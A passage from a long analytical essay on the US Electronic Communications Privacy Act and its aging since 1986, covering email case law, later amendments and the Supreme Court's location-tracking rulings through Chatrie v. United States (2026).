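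| Day 30, opened, with a copy still at the company | The company's computer | Disputed: a search warrant, or notice to Ben with a subpoena or court order |
| Day 181 | The company's computer | Notice to Ben with a subpoena or court order, or a search warrant without notice |

To intercept a message while it is on the line, agents need the same kind of order as for a telephone call, with findings on probable cause and on why ordinary methods are inadequate. But they can get one to investigate any federal felony, whereas an order for a call must concern a crime on the statutory list. Agents can meet their duty to ignore irrelevant material in a call by not listening to it, but they have to read a message to know whether it is relevant. The committee expected the officers who saw the messages first to read everything, delete what was irrelevant and pass on the rest.

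On day 30 Ben has not dialled in. The message is in temporary storage on its way to him, so this is the clearest case for a warrant. The agents need only an ordinary warrant, so they do not have to try other methods first or get a senior official's approval.

If Ben then opens the message and downloads it, and the company deletes its copy, the agents can get nothing from the company and need a warrant to search Ben's home. If the company keeps a copy, the Act is unclear, because Congress did not mention opening messages. One reading is that the copy is a backup, so the agents need a warrant until day 180. Another is that the message has reached Ben and the company is now only storing it for him, as a remote computing service would, so the agents could use a subpoena immediately. The Justice Department later favoured the second reading, which has an odd result for office email. An employer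 that runs a system for its own staff does not offer storage to the public, so it is not a remote computing service. Once an employee had opened a message there, neither set of rules would protect it.

The argument over whether opening an email should affect its legal protection still mattered decades later. The Congressional Research Service (2015) described bills that would have required a warrant for both opened and unopened email.

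By day 181, it no longer matters whether Ben has read the message. The agents can serve a grand jury subpoena, which needs no judge's approval, or ask for a court order. For the order, the 1986 Act required only "reason to believe" that the message was relevant to a legitimate inquiry, a standard Congress later raised. In either case the agents must notify Ben, but they can delay notice for 90 days at a time if it might, for example, lead him to destroy evidence. For a subpoena, a supervisor in the agents' own office can approve the first delay.

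Anna's sentence would have been better protected as a voice message, because the Senate subcommittee added a clause under which a stored recording of a human voice was still a wire communication, with the same protection as a telephone call. It would also have been better protected on her home computer, where the Fourth Amendment covered it no matter how old it was.

### What the sponsors gave up

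The sponsors' most damaging concession was on the suppression of evidence. Since 1968, no court could admit an illegally intercepted telephone call as evidence. The sponsors left electronic messages out of this rule "as a result of discussions with the Justice Department", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. If agents tapped Anna's email without an order, they would commit a crime and she could sue for at least $10,000. But a prosecutor could still read the message to the jury unless the tap had also violated the Fourth Amendment.

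*Katz* would probably have given her that constitutional argument for a message in transit, but *Miller* might have left her without one for a stored message, and the SCA did not provide for suppression either. Stored email was thus in much the same position as Roy Olmstead's calls in 1928, when the court admitted evidence that officers had broken a wiretap statute to get. Without suppression, defendants also had less reason to ask judges what the Act meant, so questions like the one about opened mail could go unanswered for a long time.

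The Act excluded cordless telephone calls from protection on the stretch between the handset and the base. The committee thought it wrong to make criminals of people who could pick up a conversation on an AM radio. This concern had some merit, since a person could do so by accident. But the sponsors had already dealt with accidents by changing the required state of mind from "willful" to "intentional", so accidentally picking up a protected call was not a crime. The exclusion also took protection away from both parties. A neighbour who deliberately listened to someone's cordless handset every evening would also hear the person at the other end, even if that person was using an ordinary telephone.

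Cellular calls received more protection, perhaps because a large new industry wanted to sell the service. Scanner enthusiasts argued that just listening should be legal, but the committee rejected this. Senator Paul Simon did obtain a lower penalty, a fine of at most $500 for a first offence, for people who listened to the radio part of an unscrambled call without a criminal or commercial purpose. Intercepting the wire part of the same call could bring five years in prison.

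Other groups also obtained exceptions. Congress exempted amateur radio and pagers that only beep, and it reduced the penalties for people who watched private satellite video at home. It also helped journalists by removing a clause under which people who secretly recorded their own conversations could be liable if they meant to cause "injurious" harm. A subject of an ABC News report had used the clause to sue the network. The final bill's definition of protected radio signals referred to particular subparts of the FCC's rules. Leahy had wanted a law for any foreseeable technology, and the bill's general definition of an electronic communication came close to that, but the exceptions tied the law to the equipment of 1986.

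The Justice Department also gained new powers. Congress added crimes to the wiretap list and let more officials approve applications. It allowed "roving" taps, which follow a suspect who keeps changing telephones to avoid surveillance. It also let the FBI demand telephone and email records, though not contents, in foreign counterintelligence cases. A senior FBI official had to certify in writing that specific facts connected the person with a foreign power. No judge took part, and the company could not tell anyone about the demand.

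The department therefore gained a good deal from a privacy bill. The ACLU could still reasonably call the bill a victory, because the alternative in 1986 was probably no protection for stored email.

### How long the Act was meant to last

Documents from the time only indirectly support Brookings's report that Congress expected the Act to need updating after a decade or perhaps two. Kastenmeier (1985), in *Electronic Communication Privacy Act of 1985*, complained that Congress had not addressed the subject for almost 20 years, and Leahy called the 1968 law "hopelessly out of date" when it was 18 years old. Given these criticisms, the two legislators are unlikely to have expected their own law to go forty years without revision. The Senate committee wrote that the technologies of communication and interception had changed dramatically and "are expected to continue to do so".

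The Act's sponsors did little to force a revision and included no sunset clause. Where they expected change, they relied on informal promises. The Justice Department agreed that for three years only the senior officials who approved telephone taps would approve applications to intercept email, and that it would give Congress 90 days' notice before changing this policy. The committee also asked to hear from the department before anyone tried to make telephone companies carry out taps themselves.

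The experts also gave Congress little reason to hurry. Weber, who planned new services at AT&T, told Leahy that the telephone network would one day carry only bits, but "not in our lifetimes".

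## How the 1986 categories aged, 1986 to 2026

### Mail that stays on the server

The 180-day rule suited people who dialled in to an email company, downloaded their messages and left little behind. Web mail ended that habit, because users read their messages in a browser while the company keeps the mailbox on its own computers. ZwillGen's *ECPA is Older than Top Gun* (2017), a law firm's commentary, dates Hotmail to 1996, Yahoo's email service to 1997 and Gmail to 2004. By 2004 storage was so cheap that Gmail gave each user a gigabyte free, and Google advertised that nobody would need to delete messages again.

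Suppose Anna emails Ben, and he reads the message in Gmail and leaves it there. Seven months later, the 1986 text lets the police demand it from Google with a subpoena if they notify Ben. If he had printed the message and put it in a drawer at home, they would need a warrant to search for it. The drafters seem to have thought of mail this old as abandoned, even though Ben is still storing it.

In a Harvard National Security Journal essay, McCutcheon compares web mail to a post office where customers have to come in to read their letters and the staff always keep a copy. How long such a post office has held a letter doesn't show whether its owner still wants it. McCutcheon says even the Justice Department has admitted that the 180-day line has no principled basis and recommended removing it.

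### In transit or in storage

The line between messages in transit and stored messages caused trouble sooner, because computers store an email several times while delivering it. Judge Lipez (2005) described the process in *United States of America v. Bradford C. Councilman*. The sender's system breaks the message into packets. Each computer on the route holds the packets in memory, reads the address and passes them on. Some computers also keep backup copies for a while. Delivery usually takes a few seconds.

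The issue first reached a federal appeals court because of a Secret Service raid in March 1990 on Steve Jackson Games, a publisher of role-playing games in Austin, Texas. The agents had a warrant to search for a stolen telephone company document about the emergency call system, and they suspected one of the publisher's employees. Among other things, they took the computer that ran the publisher's bulletin board, which had 365 users, along with 162 private emails that the recipients had not yet read. The Secret Service denied that agents or people working for them had read and deleted those emails, but the trial judge found that they had.

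In *Steve Jackson Games, Incorporated v. United States Secret Service*, Jackson and three other users each won $1,000 under the Stored Communications Act (SCA). Because damages for an unlawful interception were at least $10,000, they also argued that seizing a message before it arrives counts as intercepting it. Judge Barksdale rejected this argument in 1994. Congress had defined a wire communication, such as a telephone call, to include "any electronic storage of such communication", but had left those words out of its definition of an electronic communication, such as an email. He inferred that nobody can "intercept" an email while it is in storage.

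Barksdale's argument from the structure of the Act was stronger than his inference from the missing words. Police could get a recent stored email with an ordinary warrant. If taking unread mail counted as interception, they would need a wiretap order instead, with its time limit and duty to minimise, and the SCA's warrant rule would rarely apply. Ten years later, the inference from the missing words nearly allowed email companies to spy on their own customers.

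Bradford Councilman was vice-president of Interloc, which ran an online listing service for rare books and gave book dealers email addresses. According to the indictment, in January 1998 he had employees reprogram the mail server to copy every message from Amazon.com to a dealer before delivering it. The server copied thousands of messages, and Interloc staff read them for commercial advantage. Prosecutors charged Councilman with conspiring to violate the Wiretap Act. He replied that each message was in storage, because it was in the server's memory or on its hard disk when the server copied it. A trial judge agreed, and in 2004 so did two of the three judges who heard the government's appeal.

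On that reading, copying email would have been unlawful interception only if it was done in the wires between computers, although email is usually easier to copy inside a computer. The SCA would probably not have filled the gap, because its ban on unauthorised access does not apply to the company that provides the service. An email company could have read its customers' mail as it came in without breaking either law.

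The full court reversed the ruling in August 2005. Lipez traced the missing words to a Senate committee, which added the storage clause to the definition of a wire communication after the House had already passed the bill. The clause's only purpose was to protect voicemail, and no legislator had suggested that it reduced the protection of email. Lipez also doubted that Congress had contemplated the "existential oddity" of a message that stops being a communication inside each computer and becomes one again on leaving. The result is compatible with *Steve Jackson Games*, because copying mail on its way into the mailbox is interception but taking it from the mailbox afterwards is not. But the Act was nineteen years old by then, and a panel majority had read it the other way.

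The dispute over mail that has already arrived comes from a different phrase. The SCA's strongest protection covers messages in "electronic storage", which includes storage "for purposes of backup protection". In *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (Kozinski, 2004), the court had to decide whether that phrase covers a delivered message still on the server. In a commercial lawsuit, Alwyn Farey-Jones's lawyer had subpoenaed NetGate, the opposing company's email provider, for every email anyone at the company had sent or received. NetGate, which apparently had no lawyer, put a sample of 339 messages on a website, and Farey-Jones and his lawyer read them. Most were irrelevant, and many were personal or privileged. A magistrate called the subpoena "patently unlawful" and ordered Farey-Jones and his lawyer to pay over $9,000 in legal fees. The people whose mail they had read then sued under the SCA.

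Judge Alex Kozinski ruled for the employees. He reasoned that a copy on the server is a backup in the ordinary sense, whether or not the user has opened the message, because it is useful if the user accidentally erases their own copy. The Justice Department argued that the phrase covered only backups of messages still awaiting delivery. Kozinski answered that a backup of an undelivered message is already in temporary storage, so the department's reading would make the words about backups almost redundant.

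Kozinski then weakened his own ruling by remarking that messages are not backups if the provider's computer is the only place the user keeps them, as is often the case with web mail. The ruling would have protected Ben if he had downloaded Anna's message and left a copy on the server, but perhaps not if he had read it in a browser. In 2009 a federal court in Illinois held that the government could get opened Hotmail messages with a trial subpoena, according to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Warshak* (2010). Judges were still working out which emails the phrase covered in 2020, 34 years after Congress wrote it. That year, in *Andrea Clare v. Kevin Clare*, Kozinski's own court held that there must be a second copy, and let the case continue because the plaintiff had evidence of one.

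### Warshak: a warrant for email

Steven Warshak's Ohio company sold Enzyte, a pill for men who wanted a larger penis. At one point, the company required customers who asked for a refund to send a notarised statement that the pill had not worked, expecting that nobody would be willing to take such a statement to a notary. It also charged customers' credit cards without permission. In 2008 a jury convicted Warshak of fraud, money laundering and other crimes.

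Investigators read about 27,000 of Warshak's emails without a warrant. In October 2004 they asked his provider, NuVox, to keep copies of all his future messages and not to tell him. NuVox normally deleted a message once the customer had downloaded it, so most of these copies existed only because the government had asked for them. The Justice Department's own manual told agents not to use preservation requests in this way. The investigators collected copies with a subpoena in January 2005 and got more with a court order in May. They never renewed the first 90-day delay in notifying Warshak, but he didn't learn of the subpoena until May 2006. They had used rules for old files to collect months of new correspondence, much as a wiretap would have.

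The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, held that this violated the Fourth Amendment. The judges reasoned that a provider is "the functional equivalent of a post office or a telephone company", and police need a warrant to open a sealed letter or tap a call. NuVox's ability to read Warshak's mail did not change this, because a postman can tear open an envelope and a telephone operator in 1967 could listen to a call. NuVox's terms let it look at messages to protect its service, but that did not end Warshak's privacy either, just as hotel guests keep theirs although maids come in to change the towels.

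The hardest precedent for the court was *Miller*, the 1976 ruling that customers have no Fourth Amendment rights in their bank's records. The judges found that it did not apply, for two reasons. *Miller* involved simple business records, whereas an email account can contain confidential information of any kind. A bank's customer also gives it information for the bank to use, while NuVox only carried messages meant for someone else. The second reason is stronger, but the court said customers might still lose their expectation of privacy if their provider's terms said it would audit and monitor their email.

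The court declared the SCA unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government take email from a provider without a warrant. The emails were still admissible against Warshak because the investigators had relied in good faith on an act of Congress. As far as the judges knew, nobody had successfully challenged the SCA under the Fourth Amendment since 1986, and they did not expect investigators to see a flaw that courts had missed. The emails had also made little difference, since prosecutors had introduced only three of them at trial.

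The judges decided the constitutional question even though they could have resolved the case on the good-faith exception alone. They reasoned that if every court avoided the question, the exception would become "a perpetual shield against the consequences of constitutional violations". They added that officers could no longer assume that warrantless searches of private email were constitutional.

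The ruling bound courts in only four states, but the large email companies applied it everywhere. ZwillGen reports that it became common for providers to cite *Warshak* and insist on a warrant before they produced the contents of messages. Prosecutors could have taken a provider to court in another part of the country, but they would have risked a second defeat, and perhaps a Supreme Court ruling, to avoid applying for a warrant they could usually get. Most Americans therefore relied on company lawyers to insist on a warrant. This protected them well as long as the companies held firm, but the statute still allowed subpoenas, and a small provider that had never heard of *Warshak* might comply with one.

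### The Email Privacy Act

Congress came close to writing the practice into law. In April 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 for the Email Privacy Act, which would have required a warrant for the contents of messages whatever their age. The bill would also have set a renewable 180-day limit on each order forbidding a provider to notify its customer. It kept an exception for subpoenas from Congress.

The bill died in the Senate Judiciary Committee. ZwillGen blames a series of amendments that the coalition behind the bill would not accept. MIT Technology Review's *Why Congress Can't Seem to Fix This 30-Year-Old Law* reports that Jeff Sessions, who became attorney general the next year, led the opposition with some of his Republican colleagues. Sessions wanted to require providers to hand over messages without a court order when police declared an emergency. Existing law allowed providers to do this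 but did not require it. John Cornyn of Texas wanted to let the FBI demand records of people's email and web use without going to a judge. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which investigates financial fraud but cannot apply for criminal warrants, had also asked for a way to get email from providers. Patrick Leahy, who had sponsored the 1986 Act, and his Republican co-sponsor Mike Lee withdrew the bill from the committee's agenda because they feared the committee would weaken its privacy protections. The House passed the bill again in February 2017, but the Senate again did not.

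Brookings regrets that Congress defunded the Office of Technology Assessment, the agency that had explained email to it in 1985, and suggests restoring it or building up a similar team. Better advice might help with other technologies, but it probably would not have saved this bill, because every House member who voted had understood the problem well enough to support the solution. The bill more likely failed because of *Warshak*. Once providers were demanding warrants anyway, supporters stood to gain mainly certainty from the bill and would not accept new surveillance powers in exchange, while opponents lost little by waiting.

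### What Congress did change

ZwillGen states that Congress had not amended ECPA since 1986, which is true of the 180-day cutoff but not of the Act as a whole.

In 1994, when cordless telephones had become common in homes, Congress extended the Wiretap Act to cover their radio link. The change was a small part of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed mainly for the FBI. The FBI had warned that digital switches, call forwarding and mobile telephones were making wiretap orders hard to carry out. Earlier statutes had governed what police could take from a network, but CALEA also required telephone companies to design their networks so that they could isolate a suspect's calls and dialling data and deliver them to the police. Congress exempted email and other "information services" from the design requirement, and it raised the standard for court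 orders for stored messages to "specific and articulable facts". In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the design requirement to broadband and to internet telephone services that connect to ordinary telephones.

Security researchers have long objected that intruders can use a built-in interception point just as police can. In 2004 and 2005, someone took control of the interception functions that the manufacturer had included in the software of Vodafone's Greek network and tapped about a hundred mobile phones, including the prime minister's. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into American telephone and internet companies and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency confirmed the next month that the hackers had copied some information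 covered by such orders.

Critics blamed CALEA for this breach, and the Greek case shows that the danger they describe is real. The American evidence is less clear because the hackers also stole large numbers of ordinary call records, which telephone companies would hold without any wiretap mandate, and got deep into networks that had other security weaknesses. CALEA made one especially sensitive target available, but it does not account for the whole intrusion.

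The September 11 attacks prompted the next changes, in the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001. Congress deleted the storage clause that had confused the judges in the email cases, and police could now get a stored voicemail with an ordinary search warrant. Anna's words had been better protected in a voicemail than in an email, and Congress removed that inconsistency by lowering the protection for voicemail.

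The PATRIOT Act also extended the pen register rules to internet addressing data. Congress specified that the data could not include contents, but the two are harder to separate online. A telephone number reveals whom someone called, while a web address may reveal what they were reading or contain their search terms. Congress nevertheless kept the lenient 1986 standard for pen register orders.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 came out of a case over a federal warrant for a Microsoft customer's email, which the company stored in Ireland. In July 2016 an appeals court ruled against the government, holding that a warrant under ECPA did not reach data outside the United States. ECPA also barred American companies from giving foreign police the contents of messages, even when the police were investigating their own citizens, so they had to ask the American government through a slow diplomatic procedure.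 According to MIT Technology Review, Britain and Brazil had passed laws claiming the power to make companies disclose data stored abroad, and Jennifer Daskal, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, feared that more countries would follow.

The Supreme Court had already heard the government's appeal when Congress settled the matter by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018, and the justices then dismissed the case as moot. Under the Act, a provider subject to American jurisdiction has to produce data it controls, wherever the data is stored. The Act also lets the government make agreements that allow another country's police to request data directly from American providers. According to Brookings, there are only two such agreements so far. Daskal argues that critics have misread the Act as a broad new surveillance power, and that it left the standards for getting data unchanged.

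Congress responded to the Microsoft ruling in under two years but has not responded to *Warshak* in sixteen. Although the Justice Department lost both cases, it could still get a suspect's email with a warrant after *Warshak*. After the Microsoft ruling, even a warrant was not enough, and providers faced contradictory demands from different governments, so both the department and the providers wanted a statute. CALEA and the PATRIOT Act also gave investigators something they needed, whereas the Email Privacy Act would only have made their existing requirements stricter.

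### The parts that still work

The Act's broad prohibitions have lasted better than its detailed categories. It was written before the web existed, yet its ban on intercepting "any transfer of signs, signals, writing" covered Councilman's scheme to copy other people's email from Amazon. In 2003 the same appeals court applied the ban to a company that tracked website visitors with invisible images. Steve Jackson and his users won damages from the Secret Service under the SCA, which still makes it a crime to break into a mail server. The SCA also bars providers from revealing messages without legal grounds, which protects customers of kinds of companies that did not exist in 1986. Brookings, which lists the Act's failures at length, concludes that it needs selective updates rather than replacement.

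Even the disclosure rule depends partly on how companies made money in 1986. For remote computing services, it protects data held "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services". Social media companies also analyse what their users write, for instance to sell advertising. In 2024 a California Court of Appeal considered a murder defendant's request for messages from his dead brother's accounts. It ruled that Snap and Meta fell outside the Stored Communications Act altogether because they could use their customers' information for their own purposes. If other courts followed this reasoning, many of the largest services would no longer be bound by the Act's restrictions on disclosure. EFF, a digital rights group, urged the California Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, arguing that a provider's access to messages had never made them public.

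### Six repairs and one bill

In March 2026, for the Act's fortieth anniversary, the website Lawfare published six proposals with draft legislative language, collected in *Installing Updates to ECPA*. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) deals with the 180-day rule and opened mail, and *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* (Cooper, 2026) addresses the uneven standards across the Act. David Kris, Jim Dempsey, Paul Ohm and Daskal wrote the others, which Brookings summarises.

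| Author | Problem | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pell and Salgado | The text still lets the government take some contents without a warrant | One warrant rule for all contents, with better notice to users and suppression of unlawfully obtained evidence |
| Kris | Secrecy orders stop providers from telling customers about a demand, so customers cannot defend their rights | Customers could choose a trusted person in advance, whom the provider could notify with a court's approval |
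| Cooper | Similar kinds of surveillance have different standards and remedies | A higher standard for pen registers, the Wiretap Act's crime list and suppression rule for email, and a right for providers to challenge orders |
| Dempsey | *Carpenter* left several ways of collecting phone-location data unsettled | A warrant for all of them, including purchases from data brokers |
| Ohm | Police search the data of large numbers of users to find an unknown suspect | A ban on such searches by default, with a narrow exception for geofence warrants in serious cases |
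| Daskal | Few countries have CLOUD Act agreements, and investigators can go to a cloud company for a business's data | Agreements with bodies such as the European Union, no use of them to weaken encryption, and a duty to ask the business first |

Pell and Salgado's warrant rule would burden investigators the least, because it mostly requires what large providers have already demanded since *Warshak*. Pell and Salgado's suppression rule, like Cooper's, would matter more because it would reverse the most damaging concession that Leahy and his colleagues made to the Justice Department in 1986. The proposals from Dempsey and Ohm would restrict methods that police now use and value, so they are likely to meet the kind of resistance that stopped the Email Privacy Act.

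Congress has moved furthest on secrecy orders. Under ECPA, a judge can forbid a provider to tell a customer that investigators have asked for his data. *NDO Fairness Act*, a summary of the Senate bill from Sen. Coons's office, says that these orders were meant for a small number of investigations, but that large technology companies now receive thousands a year. Microsoft's *House passes historic reforms to rein in secret surveillance* criticizes "boilerplate" orders and notes that police must meet a much stricter standard to search a building secretly. The bill would require judges to review requests more closely before issuing an order.

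The House passed the NDO Fairness Act on 31 August 2026. It was the third time the House had passed such a bill, according to *RGS Applauds Third Passage of the NDO Fairness Act* (2026), a statement from Reform Government Surveillance, a coalition that supports it. Law360's *House Passes Bill To Curb Secret Prosecutor Orders* reports a voice vote, so there is no tally. *Rep. Fitzgerald's NDO Fairness Act Passes House of Representatives* (2026), from Fitzgerald's office, links the bill to a special counsel's subpoenas for the telephone records of members of Congress. The bill's sponsor considers those subpoenas unconstitutional. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, had introduced the Senate version in January, and it went to the Judiciary Committee, where the Email Privacy Act had died ten years earlier. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this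 Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

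## Should courts wait for legislatures? Rulings and arguments, 2001 to 2026

While Congress left most of its 1986 categories unchanged, the Supreme Court heard five cases on newer ways of watching people: a heat camera, a satellite tracker, the search of an arrested man's phone, and two kinds of phone-location records. The government lost the constitutional argument in all five. Since 2004, law professors have debated whether judges should lead while a technology is still changing or leave most of the rules to legislators. The opinions in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the latest of the five cases, review the other four and reopen much of that debate.

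### Four rulings before Chatrie

*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) arose after federal agents in a car on the street pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's house in Oregon. One wall and part of the roof were unusually warm, which suggested that he was growing marijuana under lamps. Five of the nine justices called this a search, although nobody had entered the house. Their rule applies when police use a device that is not in general public use to learn something about a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going in. Solove asked what would happen once the public did use such a device, and whether the rule applied outside the home. Shops now sell thermal cameras that plug into a phone, so a court may soon have to decide whether Kyllo would still win.

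In *United States v. Jones* (2012), investigators had attached a GPS tracker to a suspected drug dealer's car and followed it for four weeks. All nine justices agreed that this was a search, but they disagreed about why. Five relied on the physical act of attaching the tracker. One of those five also agreed with the other four that such long tracking invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy. The Court did not settle how long police could track a car without a warrant if they never touched it. It was also open to dispute whether the physical rule depended on the technical law of trespass or simply on whether officers intruded. *The Two Tests of Search Law* (2025), a law review article, argues from the older cases that intrusion is what counts.

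Police may generally search whatever a person is carrying when they arrest him, and officers in San Diego searched David Riley's smartphone on that basis. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the justices unanimously required a warrant for such searches, because a phone holds "vast quantities of personal information" that a handbag does not. They did not decide what protection people have for the records that companies keep about their phones.

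The Court considered those records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators looking into a string of Radio Shack robberies had ordered wireless carriers to say which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records located him an average of 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. The Court ruled 5–4 that getting seven days of such records was a search, even though the carriers held them. It did not decide whether police needed a warrant for less than a week of records, or for the records of everyone near a particular place.

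### Nineteen phones near a credit union

On 20 May 2019 a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Security cameras had filmed him beforehand, apparently talking on a phone. By 14 June the police still had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant. This kind of warrant requires a company to say whose phones were in a given place at a given time, whereas an ordinary warrant for records usually starts with a suspect.

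The company was Google, which kept a service called Location History. Once a user turned it on, it logged the phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. More than 500 million people had turned it on. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. As the demands grew, it worked out a three-step procedure with law enforcement officials, and the Virginia warrant followed it:

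| Step | What Google had to provide | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations, without names, of every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery | 19 |
| 2 | Locations over two hours, inside and outside the circle, for phones the police selected, still without names | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers for a smaller selection | 3 |

One of the three names was Okello Chatrie's. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and moved toward a residential area right after it.

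The circle covered about 17 acres and included a church. If Ben had been in that church with Location History on, he would have been in the first group, and the police could have tracked him home in the second step without going back to the magistrate. The data for three of the nine phones did show similar trips, to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

The trial judge thought the warrant was plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on it in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, ruled that there had been no search at all. The full Fourth Circuit then split seven to seven on that question and upheld the result in one sentence. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six.

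### Two hours of data

The government mainly argued that two hours of movements reveal little about a person, whereas *Carpenter* had involved a week. Kagan replied that even a single trip can be private, such as one to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer. Police could also draw a geofence around such a place, or around a political rally, to see who came.

She added that the amount of information police obtain has never determined whether they searched. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only the rug has still searched the house. The FBI's recordings in *Katz*, the telephone booth case, totaled 18 minutes.

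Her best argument was that Google had already recorded everyone in its database, so after the crime police could pick the two hours they wanted. A tap or a GPS tracker collects nothing until someone installs it, so police have to choose a target first. The two-hour limit made the evidence more convenient for them but did little to reduce their power, because they could have asked for any other two hours.

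The government relied on *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which officers followed a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin with the help of a radio beeper. The Court had found no search, but the car was on public roads throughout. The justices had also said that more sophisticated tracking might call for different principles. The government conceded that tracking someone into a private home would "probably" be a search, even for only two hours, but said this did not matter because Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan answered that officers cannot know in advance where the data will lead, so whether they are searching cannot depend on what they find.

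In *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision*, the law professor Tokson (2026) welcomes the result but thinks Kagan was too dismissive of duration. An officer may lawfully photograph a house from the pavement. A hidden camera that watches the same house from a utility pole for months ought to be treated differently, but a judge who may not consider duration would have to treat the two alike and might well allow both. The database argument avoids this problem because it applies only where a complete record already exists.

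### What is left of the third-party doctrine

The government also argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing his location with Google. In *Miller* and *Smith*, the 1970s cases on bank records and dialled numbers, the Court had held that customers give up their privacy in information they share with a company. It had made an exception in *Carpenter* because location records are far more revealing and nobody can use a mobile phone without creating them. Location History, by contrast, was optional, and the government estimated that only about a third of Google's account holders used it.

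Kagan doubted that users had made much of a choice. Google repeatedly asked them to turn the service on and warned people with Android phones that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location, or that the police might get the data. She also thought the government's estimate was too low, since it seemed to include account holders in countries such as China, where collecting Location History is illegal.

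She argued more broadly that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires opting in to something. Sending a Gmail message or saving a photo to Google's servers is optional in the same sense. If opting in ended constitutional protection, emails and photos could lose it too. She concluded that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

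The Court did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*, but what they still cover is now unclear. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, asked whether police need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. Card payments can show which doctor a person visits and which church they give money to, and few people could easily do without a card. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, a legal commentary, agrees that the Court has not fully explained why bank records are different, but calls the ruling narrow and incremental. Tokson thinks the third-party doctrine is on "life support". Both descriptions have some basis, because the holding covers only phone-location data, while the reasoning about opting in would cover most of what people do on their phones. Lower courts will have to choose how much of that reasoning to apply.

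### Gorsuch's property theory

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would have abandoned the *Katz* test. He asked why tracing Chatrie's movements digitally for two hours should invade his privacy when an officer could have followed him for as long without a warrant. He thought judges have no reliable way to find out which expectations Americans consider reasonable.

He started instead from the Fourth Amendment's list of "persons, houses, papers, and effects", and read "effects" to mean almost any personal property. Chatrie's agreement with Google called the data "your" information. Chatrie could edit, export or delete it, and Google promised to protect it from unauthorised access. A Virginia computer-crime statute also lists computer data as property. Google could use the data for some purposes, but Chatrie still owned it, just as a driver who leaves his keys with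 a valet still owns the car. On this reading, the government searched Chatrie's property when it made Google look through his records, and again when officers examined the results.

This theory has a firmer basis in the text than Kagan's, and it would let legislatures strengthen people's constitutional protection by declaring more kinds of data to be the user's property. But it makes that protection depend on company contracts. If Google rewrote its terms to say that it owned the data, Gorsuch's argument would be much weaker. Tokson notes that no authority has held that a user owns his Location History.

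Alito objected that the police never received Chatrie's files. Google used the files to produce a spreadsheet of facts about where certain phones had been, and Alito argued that nobody owns facts. If Chatrie had written a memoir about his crimes, he wrote, the police could have asked its proofreader whether Chatrie was at the credit union.

### Alito's dissent

Alito thought the Court should not have decided the case, because the good-faith exception would almost certainly defeat Chatrie whatever the justices said about searches, and Google had already made the procedure obsolete. He called the result an "advisory opinion". Kagan answered that, under the 1984 ruling that created the exception, judges were free to decide the constitutional question first, to guide police in future. Alito's approach would make new questions very hard to resolve. Officers can nearly always claim good faith when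 the law is unsettled, and it would stay unsettled if the Court refused such cases for that reason.

On the constitutional question, he argued that *Carpenter* favoured the government. *Carpenter* had emphasised the length of the tracking, how much it revealed and how little choice the customer had, and Chatrie's claim was weaker on all three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter*, agreed with him on this, which suggests that the ruling was a bigger change than Kagan made it sound.

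Alito also wrote that legislatures kept the main responsibility for regulating new investigative methods even after *Katz*, and that the Court had been reluctant to add constitutional rules where legislatures had set up a reasonable scheme. But he identified no statute on geofence warrants that the majority had failed to respect, and the three-step scheme came from Google and the police.

### What the Fourth Circuit must decide

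The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step and whether the good-faith exception still applies. Chatrie argues that the first step was an open-ended general warrant because Google had to look through every user's records to find 19 phones. He compares this to opening every safe-deposit box in a bank because one of them contains contraband. The government replies that the police asked for specific information and had good reason to believe that Google had it.

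Just Security points out that if the judges accept Chatrie's argument, it would rule out not only geofence warrants but also "tower dumps", in which police get the records of every phone that connected to a particular tower, and searches of Google's records for everyone who looked up a certain poison. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has already held that geofence warrants are general warrants and always unconstitutional. The Supreme Court seems to have left that ruling in place.

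Chatrie's objection to the second and third steps is narrower and probably stronger. The warrant let the police choose which phones to examine further and required only that they "attempt to narrow down the list". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that this gave officers a decision that belonged to the magistrate. The police had first asked for additional data and account details for all 19 phones, and shortened the list only because Google insisted. Jackson called this a "roving commission", the phrase Justice Clark had used against New York's eavesdropping law in *Berger*.

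### Five to nine years late

In all five cases, years passed between the search and the ruling:

| Case | Search | Ruling | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kyllo* | January 1992 | June 2001 | Over nine years |
| *Jones* | September 2005 | January 2012 | Over six years |
| *Riley* | August 2009 | June 2014 | Under five years |
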